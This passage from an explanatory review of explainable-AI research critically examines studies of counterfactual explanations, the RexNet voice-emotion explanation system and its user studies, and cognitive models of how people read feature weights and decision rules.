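The result is less reassuring when safe and unsafe cases are separated. According to the published confidence intervals, the counterfactual group did about 15 percentage points better than the causal group when the action was safe, but about 8 points worse when it was unsafe. Since the only answers were yes and no, the counterfactual group must have said yes more often in both cases. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. But counterfactuals may also have made people more willing to take risks. If a real driving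 app had this effect, the harm from more people deciding to drive over the limit would far outweigh the savings on taxi fares.

Their third experiment gives some support to Yang and colleagues' idea of projection. The AI was wrong about every case, and 184 people tried to predict its decisions after seeing 16 of these mistakes. They predicted its decisions about drinking less accurately than its decisions about chemicals, probably because they kept relying on what they already knew about alcohol. They would have found it hard to keep believing that AI systems are usually right after so many obvious errors.

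Counterfactuals can also persuade people to change their minds. Byrne reports experiments in which people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. When an AI recommended the option they had rejected, between a fifth and a quarter of people switched. Between a third and nearly a half switched when the AI gave a counterfactual explanation, while a causal explanation seemed to make no difference. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so switching made the choice neither better nor worse, and the result shows only that the counterfactual explanation was persuasive.

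Preferences may also depend on the reader's role. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were, perhaps because patients care more about what could have changed their diagnosis. Given the drinking experiments, though, their greater satisfaction is weak evidence that they understood the AI better.

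### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and helicopters on a seven-point scale. Most people gave themselves high marks, but their ratings fell after they tried to write a step-by-step account of how each device worked. The ratings fell again after they answered a specific question, such as how to pick a lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

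The illusion is a problem for any study that asks users whether an explanation helped them understand an AI. A loan officer may feel that she understands the payslip checker because she recognises the words "font" and "spacing", and realise that she doesn't only when she has to predict its verdict. Asking her to write down how the system works would help her notice the gap, but perhaps not fully. In 2021 Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that this exercise corrected people's confidence less when they explained how an AI detects skin cancer than when they explained how a doctor does.

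Warren and colleagues raise the possibility that the illusion explains the high ratings of counterfactuals. The ratings are consistent with this account but do not establish it, because someone can find an explanation satisfying without believing that she has mastered the system. Celar and Byrne's results count somewhat against it, since their participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful but were no more confident in their predictions afterwards. To test for the illusion directly, researchers would have to ask people to rate their understanding, explain the AI's decisions, and then rate their understanding again.

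### Interpreting an output and explaining a mechanism

Some readers need to know what a system's output means for them, but not how the system works. On this basis, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An explanation, in this narrower sense, describes the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

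The distinction rests on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to this theory, people store information at several levels of detail at once, from exact figures to a simple "gist", such as the difference between some risk and no risk. They prefer to base decisions on the simplest version that still separates their options.

One of Broniatowski's own examples tests the distinction. An AI system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a patient with a sore throat. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms and the weight of each, and shows that they add up to a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a bacterial infection. The interpretation is that antibiotics almost certainly would not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people if used unnecessarily.

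The distinction is useful for deciding what to show to whom. An engineer looking for a badly weighted symptom needs the list, while a patient deciding whether to ask for pills needs the interpretation. But turning "5 to 10 per cent" into "almost certainly would not help" requires a judgement about how much the risk matters. For a patient with a weak immune system, a one-in-ten chance of infection may be a good reason to prescribe. Broniatowski accepts that an expert might prescribe on the principle of "better safe than sorry".

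The interpretation also gives the doctor little chance of catching a mistake. If the system had wrongly recorded that the patient's tonsils had no white patches, the statements about side effects and resistance would still be true, and nothing in the interpretation would reveal the error. To catch it, the doctor would need to see at least the part of the mechanism that dealt with the tonsils.

A counterfactual could provide that part without the full list of weights, by stating that the system would have recommended a test if the patient had had white patches on the tonsils. This describes how the mechanism behaves, so it counts as an explanation in Broniatowski's sense, but it also shows the doctor what to check before she sends the patient home.

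## RexNet, a system built on all three stages

RexNet, short for Relatable Explanation Network, takes a single voice recording and produces a heatmap, a list of cues and a comparison. It classifies the voice as neutral, calm, happy, fearful, surprised, sad, disgusted or angry. Zhang and Lim trained it on 7,356 three-second clips of actors reading sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door".

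Suppose RexNet classes one of these clips as angry, but the user expected "happy". She selects "happy" as the alternative, and the system then presents the same speaker in a happy voice, a list of differences between the two voices, and a coloured bar marking the moments that mattered most. The online demonstration, *Relatable Explanations*, includes an explanation for a voice that RexNet classed as happy. That voice is shriller, louder, higher-pitched and faster than the chosen alternative, with fewer pauses.

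### The contrastive heatmap

Grad-CAM scores each region of the spectrogram for its importance to RexNet's initial prediction. But some regions may matter for every emotion, just as a network that reads faces might always rely on the eyes. Highlighting them does not help to explain why the answer was "angry" and not "happy", so RexNet reduces their scores with the formula

c = a × (1 − b)

where a is the region's importance for the predicted emotion, b is its importance for the alternative, and both run from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to invented figures and compares it with simply subtracting b from a.

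| Word | Importance for "angry" | Importance for "happy" | Contrastive importance | Simple subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kids" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 |
| "door" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.5 |
| "talking" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −0.8 |

An ordinary heatmap for "angry" would mark "Kids" most strongly, while the contrastive one marks "door". Zhang and Lim prefer their formula to subtraction because it leaves some importance to regions that matter for both emotions. If both scores were 0.9, subtraction would give zero and the formula would give 0.09.

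In the last row, the formula nearly removes "talking" from the map, even though the network rated its sound as happy. This is a weakness because a user who wants to know why the answer was not "happy" might well want to see the strongest evidence for happiness.

If the user has not chosen an alternative, RexNet can average the discount over the seven other emotions. Either way, the user sees the result as a purple bar under the words.

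### Six vocal cues

The cues come from Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka's 2001 study of how voices express emotion. Zhang and Lim chose six that most people already have words for and left out technical ones such as formant frequency.

| Cue | What the software measures | Angry voices compared with happy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Shrillness | Share of the sound's energy above 500 Hz | Higher |
| Loudness | Average amplitude | Higher |
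| Average pitch | Mean of the voice's fundamental frequency | Similar |
| Pitch range | How much that frequency varies | Similar |
| Speaking rate | Words per second | Lower |
| Pauses | Share of the clip that is silent | Higher |

The software calculates these cues with fixed formulas, so this part of RexNet needs no training. For example, it calculates pitch range as the standard deviation of the fundamental frequency across the highlighted moments. The cues therefore depend on the heatmap, as in the perceptual account, and a poor heatmap can distort them. More abstract cues, such as a "questioning" or "nasal" sound, have no simple formula, so people would have to label examples for a network to learn from.

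### The same voice in another emotion

To compare the angry voice with a happy one, RexNet needs a happy recording that is otherwise nearly the same, but most happy clips in the collection have a different speaker or different words.

Zhang and Lim use distance to explain why this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user's clip is 10 units away from a typical angry recording and 12 from a typical happy one, and that 9 units of each distance come from differences in speaker and wording. The happy recording is only 1.2 times as far away as the angry one, so the clip is hard to classify. Without the irrelevant differences, the distances are 1 and 3, and the clip is clearly closer to the angry recording.

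RexNet tries to remove these differences by generating the happy voice from the clip itself. It uses StarGAN-VC, a voice-conversion system that trains three networks together. A generator converts the recording to the chosen emotion, a classifier checks whether the result has that emotion, and a discriminator checks whether it sounds like a real recording. The generator also has to convert its result back into the original, which makes it less likely to change the words or the speaker.

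### Comparing the cues and choosing an emotion

RexNet measures the six cues in both recordings and subtracts one set from the other. One small network uses the differences, along with internal summaries of the two recordings, to choose the final emotion. Layer-wise relevance propagation then estimates how much each cue contributed to that choice. A second small network uses the differences, these estimates and the same summaries to label each difference "lower", "similar" or "higher" for the user.

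These words may describe the two emotions in general rather than the two recordings. Zhang and Lim got the correct answers for training the second network by comparing emotions across all the actors. If angry voices were significantly louder than happy ones overall, the correct word for loudness was "higher". If there was no significant difference, it was "similar". Every angry clip compared with a happy one would then have the same six correct answers, the ones in the table above.

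The second network also receives the summaries, which carry information about the emotions, so it could learn to give the standard list for each pair of emotions and ignore the measurements. It might then give "higher loudness" for an actor whose anger is unusually quiet. Zhang and Lim report that the words were correct 71.9 per cent of the time, but they scored the words against the same standard answers. A stricter test would compare each word with the measured difference between the two clips.

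### How well the parts work

Zhang and Lim trained RexNet on 80 per cent of the clips and tested it on the rest.

| Measure | RexNet | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Initial emotion correct | 79.5% | 75.7% for the ordinary network |
| Final emotion correct | 78.5% | 75.7% for the ordinary network |
| Cue words correct | 71.9% | 33.3% for guessing |
| Synthetic voice classed as the intended emotion | 30.7% | 12.5% for guessing |
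| Synthetic voice classed as the right speaker | 60.2% | 4.2% for guessing |

Zhang and Lim credit the explanation modules with making RexNet more accurate than the ordinary network. But RexNet's initial prediction was one percentage point more accurate than the one it made after comparing the cues. They expected this loss because interpretable models are often slightly less accurate. RexNet's gain over the ordinary network therefore seems to come from training one network on several related tasks, not from reaching the answer through human-like steps. The differences are also small. On a test set of about 1,470 clips, one percentage point is about 15 clips, and training the same networks again could easily shift the results by that much.

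In *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022), Lim makes a bolder claim about a machine that thinks more like a human: "Not only is it more interpretable, it actually performs better." The article comes from NUS Computing, part of the National University of Singapore, where both researchers worked. It also says RexNet beat state-of-the-art techniques, but Zhang and Lim compared it with their own basic network. Their paper won a best paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

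The heatmap explains RexNet's initial prediction, so when the final prediction is different, the heatmap doesn't explain the answer RexNet gives. This happens for at least about one clip in a hundred, since the two predictions differ in accuracy by about a point.

The synthetic voices were the weakest part of RexNet. A classifier recognised the intended emotion less than a third of the time, which Zhang and Lim judged too low for people to use. In both user studies, they replaced the synthetic voices with real recordings of the same actor reading the same sentence in another emotion. This was a sensible way to test the idea, but it would not work in most real settings. A call centre, for instance, would not have recordings of each caller saying the same sentence in eight emotions.

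Voice conversion has improved since then. *Emotion-Aware Prefix* (2026) reports raising the share of converted voices with the intended emotion from 47.5 to 91.2 per cent, while preserving the words and the speaker's identity. Listeners may still find emotions in converted voices harder to identify than such scores imply. In *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues asked 17 Mandarin speakers to identify emotions in human recordings and AI-cloned voices. They were slower and less accurate with the cloned voices for happiness, sadness and anger, but not for fear. The cloning task was easier than RexNet's in one respect, because the cloning system copied an actor's emotion into another person's voice, whereas RexNet has to create an emotion that the original recording lacks.

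### Fourteen people thinking aloud

Zhang and Lim recruited 14 people from a university mailing list for the think-aloud study, which took place over Zoom. For each of three clips, participants named the emotion, saw RexNet's answer with some combination of explanations, and could then change their own answer. Zhang and Lim used only clips for which RexNet was right and its explanations were coherent.

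Participants had mixed opinions of the heatmap. One was pleased that it marked "talking", which she had also thought important. Others disliked bars that ran across several words or covered the gaps between them, and one would have preferred the text itself to be coloured. Zhang and Lim suggest training the network to favour words over gaps. However, a pause is one of their six cues, so a highlighted gap could be a faithful explanation.

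Many participants found the comparison clips intuitive but could still reach the wrong answer with them. One compared a sad voice with sad, neutral and happy recordings and judged it neutral. Another found the neutral and calm recordings too similar to be useful. Zhang and Lim think the cue list would have helped her by naming the differences.

One participant used the cue of low shrillness to confirm that a voice was sad, but another disagreed that the happy and surprised clips had a similar speaking rate. Such disagreements are to be expected if the cues describe emotions in general. Some people found the cues too abstract and preferred to listen to the clips. Zhang and Lim attribute this preference to the difference between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and note that a recording contains far more information than six words.

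Participants also relied on how the tone changed over the sentence, which RexNet did not measure. They associated a rising tone with surprise and a falling tone with sadness. RexNet's pitch range cannot distinguish the two, because a rise and a fall of the same size have the same range. Newer systems include this information. For example, *EmotionThinker* (2026) describes a speech model that explains emotions in sentences, using the intonation contour and the stressed word as well as pitch, energy and speed.

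### The controlled study

For the main experiment, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 14 who never played a clip. They assigned participants at random to five groups, which would leave about 32 people in each. One group had no explanations, and the others had the heatmap, the comparison clips, the clips with cues, or all three.

All participants began with a tutorial and had to pass a test on reading the heatmap and hearing simple differences in cues. Even the group without explanations had therefore practised listening for cues, which may have narrowed the gaps between groups. Participants then practised on eight clips. For each clip, they named the emotion unaided, named it again with their group's explanation, and then saw the correct answer.

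The main part had 16 clips and no feedback. RexNet's answer stayed hidden because people in a pilot study had simply copied it. Participants divided 100 per cent among the possible emotions, for example 70 per cent neutral, 20 per cent angry and 10 per cent surprised, and the main measure was the percentage they gave to the correct one. Because they made many comparisons, Zhang and Lim counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below .005.

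| Explanation | Decisions compared with no explanation | Helpfulness compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | No improvement | Slightly higher, but short of the threshold (p = .0443) |
| Comparison clips | Better, but short of the threshold (p = .0160) | Higher |
| Clips and cues | Better (p = .0007) | Higher |
| Heatmap, clips and cues | No improvement | Higher |

People in all five groups were about equally confident in their answers. Those who had the full set thought it was helpful, but it did not significantly improve their decisions. A survey of users' opinions would not have revealed this problem. Opinions were similarly misleading in the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, where people preferred the explanations that helped them less.

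In the statistical analysis, the type of explanation also had a far weaker effect than differences between participants, emotions and clips did. Some participants were much better than others at recognising emotions unaided, and some emotions and clips were much easier than others.

### What the clips and cues contributed

Zhang and Lim conclude that adding meaningful cues to examples makes them more useful. The results suggest this, but the published tests compare each group only with the group that had no explanation. That comparison was significant for clips with cues and not for clips alone, which is not enough to show that clips with cues were better than clips alone. No group had only the cues, so the experiment also cannot show whether cues would have worked without the clips.

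Participants' written comments give some support to the cues. One reported a better sense of pitch and loudness, and another used the cues to decide which qualities of the voice to listen for. A third said that the cues saved effort when she felt unsure. During practice, people heard differences in speaking rate and shrillness most accurately, and differences in pauses and pitch range least accurately. A designer could use this result to choose cues that listeners can check.

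The clips may have helped for a simpler reason. RexNet's answer was hidden, but participants seem to have been able to choose any emotion as the alternative, including the correct one. If they chose the correct one, they would have heard the same actor read the same sentence with the emotion they were trying to name. One participant described narrowing down the emotions, listening to a clip of each, and giving the highest rating to the one that matched. This is a good way to identify an emotion, but it requires no understanding of how RexNet works. A set of labelled recordings without any AI might have helped just as much.

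The cues could have made matching even easier. An emotion compared with itself should be "similar" on all six cues, so a participant could have tried emotions until one was similar on all six. Zhang and Lim do not mention anyone doing this. They could have prevented it by removing the correct emotion from the list of alternatives, but they would have had to remove some others too so that its absence didn't reveal the answer.

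Zhang and Lim describe the task as a test of forward simulation, but participants named the emotion the actor was portraying, not the one they expected RexNet to choose. Since RexNet was right about every clip, both questions had the same correct answer, and someone good at recognizing emotion in a voice could score highly while ignoring RexNet. Some participants did ignore it, including one who wrote, "I trust my own instincts."

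The experiment cannot measure appropriate reliance because people never saw RexNet's answers, so they could not follow or overrule them, and were never given a clip that it had got wrong. In the modelling tests, RexNet's final answer was wrong for about one clip in five. An explanation of one of those answers might have helped people notice the mistake or made the wrong answer more convincing.

Zhang and Lim acknowledge that hiding the answer made the task less realistic. They also point out that most people are already skilled at recognising emotions in voices and need little help. They expect relatable explanations to be more useful for tasks that require explicit knowledge, such as diagnosing a fault from engine noise.

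### Why the full set did not help

People with all three explanations had the same clips and cues as the most successful group, plus a heatmap. Zhang and Lim conclude that the heatmap cancelled the benefit of the other two. They suspect participants had too much information to use. When participants described the full set, they mentioned the bar, the clips or the cues separately. None described using them together, and one was not sure how to apply it all.

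This is plausible given how little working memory can hold, but Zhang and Lim did not measure cognitive load in this study. People spent an average of 26.1 seconds on each clip with the full set of explanations and 21.0 seconds with none, a difference that was not significant. People given the full set may have spread the same amount of attention over more material, or they may have glanced at the explanations and gone with their first impression, as one participant said she did. The time limit was probably not the cause, because the bonus for finishing quickly allowed a minute per clip.

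The heatmap may also have misled people. One participant trusted the bar to show the most important part of the sentence and then chose the wrong emotion. If a voice sounds sad mainly because it is slow throughout, a listener who concentrates on one highlighted word would miss the best evidence. Another participant, who had only the heatmap, found that the highlighted moments did not match the voice. Zhang and Lim recommend leaving heatmaps out unless designers can make them more precise and meaningful. In the NUS article, Lim says that combining explanations has a benefit "but you need to be careful in fine tuning it".

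Zhang and Lim report no direct comparison between the full set and the clips with cues, so the difference between them may be smaller than it appears. With about 32 people in each group, the heatmap may have done only slight harm, or the successful group may have benefited slightly from chance.

Only the full set had a part for each of the perceptual account's three stages: selection, organisation and interpretation. If matching these stages helped people understand explanations, the group that saw the full set should have done best. Instead, the most successful group saw an explanation with no part for selection. This is only modest evidence against the design, because a more accurate heatmap might have performed better.

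Even if the study had succeeded, it would not have tested the stages, because each added part also gave people more information. To control for this, Zhang and Lim could have added a group that read the cues, the important moments and the comparison as one mixed list. They base their claim to have validated the framework on the 14 people who thought aloud, but those people's behaviour shows at most how people judge voices, not how they read explanations.

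### Follow-ups

No direct replication of the controlled study seems to have appeared, and explanations of this kind are still uncommon for sound. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, report that the field still relies mainly on attribution to parts of the input and that researchers have developed concept-based methods mostly for images. Several later studies have adopted parts of RexNet's design.

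Zhang and Lim suggested attaching separate cues to each highlighted moment, so that the heatmap would show what mattered as well as where. Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) took a similar approach in *Beyond saliency*, using an ordinary emotion classifier. Their software finds the five most important moments in a clip, each 0.15 seconds long, and measures six cues in each, including loudness, pitch and shrillness. In correctly classified clips, the highlighted moments were much louder for angry voices than for sad ones (about 2.0 versus 0.2 on a scale of perceived loudness).

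That difference is unsurprising, since angry people usually speak louder. Comparing the highlighted moments with the whole clip was a better check. For anger, the highlighted moments were louder, as Nasr and colleagues expected, but also lower in pitch, which goes against the usual pattern for angry voices. Measuring a cue at an important moment shows only that the cue was present, and the classifier may have been using something else. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people would find these explanations easier to use.

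The NUS article mentioned plans to apply RexNet to heart murmurs, and Lim's group has since studied them with a different design. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that diagnoses heart valve faults from sound recordings. It explains each diagnosis by drawing the shape of the murmur over a chart of the sound. In aortic stenosis, for example, the murmur grows louder and then fades, so the shape rises and falls. Medical students learn these shapes.

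Seven students worked through 40 cases between them and saw three types of explanation.

| Explanation | Cases in which the student trusted the AI |
|---|---|
| Murmur shape | 12 of 14 |
| Heatmap over a spectrogram | 5 of 13 |
| Coloured bar over time, as in RexNet | 8 of 13 |

All but one of the students ranked the murmur shape as the most convincing. One student said that the bar made her trust the AI less, because she could not tell from a list of important moments what the AI had found there. The study was small, and again every diagnosis was correct, so more trust was always the right response. It also did not compare the shape with a cue in words, such as "grows louder, then fades", which Lim and colleagues suggest for future work. That comparison would show whether the students needed the drawing or only a term they already knew.

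Combining examples with named differences has done well in a larger experiment on a different type of data. In *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Lim's group with a different Zhang as first author, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries with an AI's help. Some saw only similar cases, such as other houses with their prices. Others also saw how the price would change as each feature of a similar house changed, step by step, until it matched the house in question.

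People who saw these steps made more accurate estimates and gave narrower price ranges than the other groups. A simpler version, which assumed that each extra square foot adds the same amount, was no better than the examples alone. The steps followed the AI's calculations more closely than the simpler version did, so naming the differences may help only when the explanation also describes their effects accurately. RexNet's "higher" and "lower" omit these effects. A listener learns that an angry voice is louder than a happy one, but not how much quieter the angry voice would have to be for RexNet to change its answer.

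## How users reason with feature weights and rules

The perceptual account is less useful when the input is a table. The designer of a loan form has already divided the applicant's information into named facts such as income and debt, so the loan officer doesn't have to search a scene or group raw sound into cues. The officer still has to choose which facts to attend to and work out what they imply, but this is closer to reasoning than to perceiving. Brian Lim, who co-created RexNet, has also co-written three papers on this kind of reasoning.

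### Matching explanations to errors in reasoning

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) objected that developers gave little justification for the types of explanation they chose. They proposed a framework in which developers first consider how people reason and where their reasoning goes wrong, then choose an explanation that would help. People often rely on quick mental shortcuts, and psychologists have catalogued more than 50. The researchers picked four biases that lead doctors to wrong diagnoses and suggested explanations to counter each one.

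| Bias | Error in diagnosis | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The patient resembles typical cases of one disease, so the doctor overlooks another that fits better | Typical patients for each diagnosis, and how this patient differs from them |
| Availability | A memorable disease seems more common than it is | How common each diagnosis is |
| Anchoring | The doctor settles on a first idea too early | Attributions for several diagnoses, and changes that would overturn the first one |
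| Confirmation | The doctor looks only for evidence in favour of an idea | The patient's measurements and their attributions, shown before the AI's answer |

The last suggestion reverses the usual design, which shows the answer and the AI's confidence first and keeps the details for users who ask.

Wang and colleagues tried the framework with 14 hospital doctors, who had worked for 2.9 years on average. The doctors thought aloud while diagnosing one or two intensive care patients with an AI tool. Most did not want to see its answer first. One wanted to form his own list of possible diagnoses "instead of being influenced by system prediction". Another saw that the tool was right about his first patient, began with its answer for the second, and reached a wrong diagnosis. This looks like confirmation bias, but it is only one case. The attributions were also a problem for one doctor, who thought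 it contradictory that the two blood pressure readings pushed the prediction of a heart attack in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so the exercise did not test whether any of the four remedies reduces the bias it targets. To test the last remedy, they could have shown half the doctors the measurements first and the other half the answer first. They present the exercise as a first step and say that such frameworks usually gain acceptance through debate or the test of time.

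The framework would be hard to refute in any case, because it suggests what might help but, unlike a cognitive model, cannot predict how often a reader will get the right answer.

### A program that imitates a reader

A cognitive model is a program that imitates the steps of a person's thinking. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built one to imitate people reading feature attributions. (This Wang is not the Wang of the 2019 framework.) The task is forward simulation, in which a person sees five facts about a case and predicts which of two labels the AI gave it.

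The program stores earlier cases along with the AI's answers, but older cases fade from its memory. It uses only some of the facts and applies a decision rule to reach an answer. The researchers tune a few numbers in the program, called parameters, until its answers resemble those of a particular person.

When the program relies on memory, each remembered case gets the weight

e^(−αd) / √t

where d is the difference between the remembered case and the new one on the facts the person attends to, t is the time since the person saw it, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as the difference grows. A case four times as old counts half as much, and the program forgets a case entirely once it passes a certain age. The probability of predicting a label is that label's share of the total weight. The exponential is the one that Yang, Folke and Shafto used in their theory of how people read heatmaps.

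To find out which decision rules people use, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud during the task. The students saw either no explanation or one of two kinds of bar chart. In the attribution chart, each bar pointed towards one label or the other. The importance chart hid the AI's answer and showed only how strongly each fact supported it, with any opposing contribution set to zero. The researchers found four strategies.

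| Strategy | What the person does | When students used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Picks the facts that have generally separated the two labels, and recalls cases with similar values | With no chart, or when ignoring a confusing one |
| Salient features | Picks the facts with the longest bars in this case, and recalls cases with similar values | With the importance chart |
| Attribution sum | Adds up the bars for and against each label | With the attribution chart, or with the importance chart after guessing each bar's direction |
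| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the values | With the importance chart |

The last strategy is a misreading. One student labeled a wine type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. But a fact can be important because its value is high or because it is low, and the two cases may point to different labels.

### Two readings of one chart

The invented loan model from earlier shows how two strategies can lead to different answers. It approves applicants who score at least 60 points, and the average applicant scores 65. A new applicant earns £30,000, owes £4,000 and has been in her job for seven years. Her attribution chart has four bars: +5 for the average applicant's margin above the threshold, −10 for income, +3 for debt and +4 for years in the job.

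One loan officer adds up the bars, gets +2, and correctly predicts that the model will lend. A second officer uses the salient-features strategy and looks only at the longest bar, which is income. She remembers three earlier applicants. In the table, d is the gap in income as a share of £50,000, t is the number of cases since she saw each applicant, and α is 10.

| Remembered applicant | d | t | Weight |
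|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000, refused | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| £35,000, approved | 0.1 | 3 | 0.21 |
| £50,000, approved | 0.4 | 1 | 0.02 |

The refused applicant accounts for 0.50 of the total weight of 0.73, so the second officer predicts a refusal with a probability of about 68 per cent. She has read the chart correctly but used it only to decide what to remember. The number of facts a person attends to can matter as much as their strategy. If the first officer had added only the two longest bars, she would have got −5 and also predicted a refusal.

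The students in the think-aloud study used the second officer's strategy only with the importance chart. When the bars had directions, all the students added the bars up.

### How well people predicted the AI

In the main study, 335 online participants predicted an AI's labels for people's incomes, types of forest or the quality of wine. Another 165 had failed questions about how to read the display. Each participant practised on ten cases with feedback, predicted 18 cases with their type of chart and 18 without it, and then repeated the procedure. The group with no explanation never saw a chart.

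| Correct predictions | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart visible | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance chart visible | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Practised with attribution, chart now hidden | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Practised with importance, chart now hidden | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never saw a chart | 68% | 58% | 61% |

The bars in the attribution chart are meant to sum to the AI's output, so adding them up nearly reveals its answer. A score of 95 per cent on forests therefore shows that people can compare red and blue bars, but not that they learned how the AI classifies forests. Without the chart, the same people did no better than those who had never seen one.

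Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend that practising with either chart significantly improved later predictions made without it. Their published comparisons support this in only one of six cases, the importance chart for wine. The study may have missed real learning because the group without charts included only about one in seven participants, or roughly 16 people per topic.

### Inferring the strategies

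The researchers could not ask people to explain every answer, so they inferred the strategies by fitting each one to a participant's 18 answers and keeping the one with the best score. With the importance chart visible, 37 to 39 per cent of the sets of answers looked like adding, which was also the most accurate strategy. Another 22 to 35 per cent fitted the sensitive-features strategy, which ignores the chart. Importance categorisation was rare, at 3 to 7 per cent. About 14 per cent of participants seemed to be guessing.

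Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the variety of misreadings to the missing negative contributions. They suspect that heatmaps that discard negative values, such as Grad-CAM's, have the same weakness.

They compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning models: a decision tree, a small neural network, and a method that copies the label of the most similar cases. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the answer a person chose, calculated from the published fit. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

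| | No chart | Importance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAX | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Best of the other three | 56% | 55% | 65% |

CoAX fits better, but it also had more freedom, because the researchers chose the best strategy for each person after seeing that person's answers. Statisticians often correct for such freedom with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for every parameter. Lower scores are better. The published scores are hard to believe, because the paper marks CoAX as the best for the attribution chart even though it scores 25.7 and the neural network scores 21.3.

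Pure guessing is one of CoAX's options, and with no parameters it would score 25.0. If CoAX always keeps the lowest score, its averages should never exceed 25.0, but they range from 25.7 to 26.0. The fit in the table above implies a score of about 20 for the attribution chart, which would put CoAX ahead again, so the error may be in how the penalty was calculated. A cleaner test would be to fit CoAX to half of a person's answers and predict the other half.

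### Experiments on simulated users

The researchers then ran experiments on 100 simulated users per condition, varying the number of practice cases, the number of facts and the attribution method. More practice improved the predictions of users without a chart up to a point, while users with the attribution chart did equally well from the start. Adding facts made the task harder without a chart but easier with the attribution chart. A simple method that measures how sensitive the output is to each input performed worst of the four attribution methods.

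Bin Rawshan and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses to test with real people. The hypothesis about adding facts seems the least reliable, because the simulated users kept the same mix of strategies whether they saw one fact or nine. A person faced with nine bars might well stop adding them up and look only at the longest.

### Rules or weights

Earlier in 2026, the same team published *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which presents CoXAM, the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model. CoXAM covers two types of explanation. One gives each fact a fixed weight, and the reader multiplies each fact's value by its weight and adds up the results. The other is a decision tree, a set of rules that the reader follows from the top. For example, the reader might first check whether a wine's alcohol is above 11 per cent, and then whether its vinegar taint is below some limit. Both types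 describe the AI's behaviour in general, so they stay the same from case to case.

Twenty-four students thought aloud while doing two tasks. In the first, they predicted the AI's answer. Some students given weights did rough arithmetic, while others judged by feel whether each value was high and which way it pushed the answer. The paper calls this second strategy "feature attribution", which here means a way of thinking, not a type of explanation. Students given rules followed the branches of the tree.

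In the second task, students had to change one fact so that the AI would give the opposite answer. With weights, they worked backwards through the sum, either by arithmetic or by feel. With rules, they changed a fact enough to cross one of the tree's thresholds. With either type, some students repeated the change they had made last time.

CoXAM stores each weight and each part of the tree as a separate memory, which becomes easier to recall with use and harder with time. When it predicts an answer, clear evidence leads to a quick and reliable choice, while a sum close to zero leads to a slow and error-prone one. Its main addition to CoAX is that it chooses between strategies, using the formula

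value = chance of being right − γ × seconds taken

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. On wine, with the explanation visible, simulated users were right 72.1 per cent of the time in 8.7 seconds with rules, and 75.5 per cent of the time in 11.2 seconds going by feel with weights. The second strategy takes 2.5 seconds longer and gains 3.4 percentage points. Someone who would give up more than about 1.4 points of accuracy to save a second should therefore use the rules. A small neural network, trained by trial and error on other datasets, makes these choices for the simulated user.

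When both types of explanation were available, CoXAM tended to select the rules, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute to speed. But the timings rest partly on assumptions of one second to read an item and two seconds for a calculation, and the researchers did not try to match how long real people took. Real users may therefore not show the same preference.

### What people did with rules and weights

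The main study had 340 participants, after another 300 people had failed the screening questions. The participants predicted an AI's answers for 40 wines or mushrooms and then tried to reverse its answers for 40 more. The researchers chose the cases so that the explanation agreed with the AI in 90 per cent of them.

People given rules did worse when they had to recall them than when they could see them. They got 78.7 per cent of the mushrooms right with the tree in view and 63.9 per cent from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. People given weights did about equally well either way.

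Neither weights nor rules were better overall. In the wine task, people working from memory scored 72.3 per cent with weights and 63.9 per cent with rules. In the mushroom task, people who could see the explanation scored 78.7 per cent with rules and 65.6 per cent with weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suit wine because its quality rises or falls fairly steadily with each fact, while the facts about mushrooms have less regular effects. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

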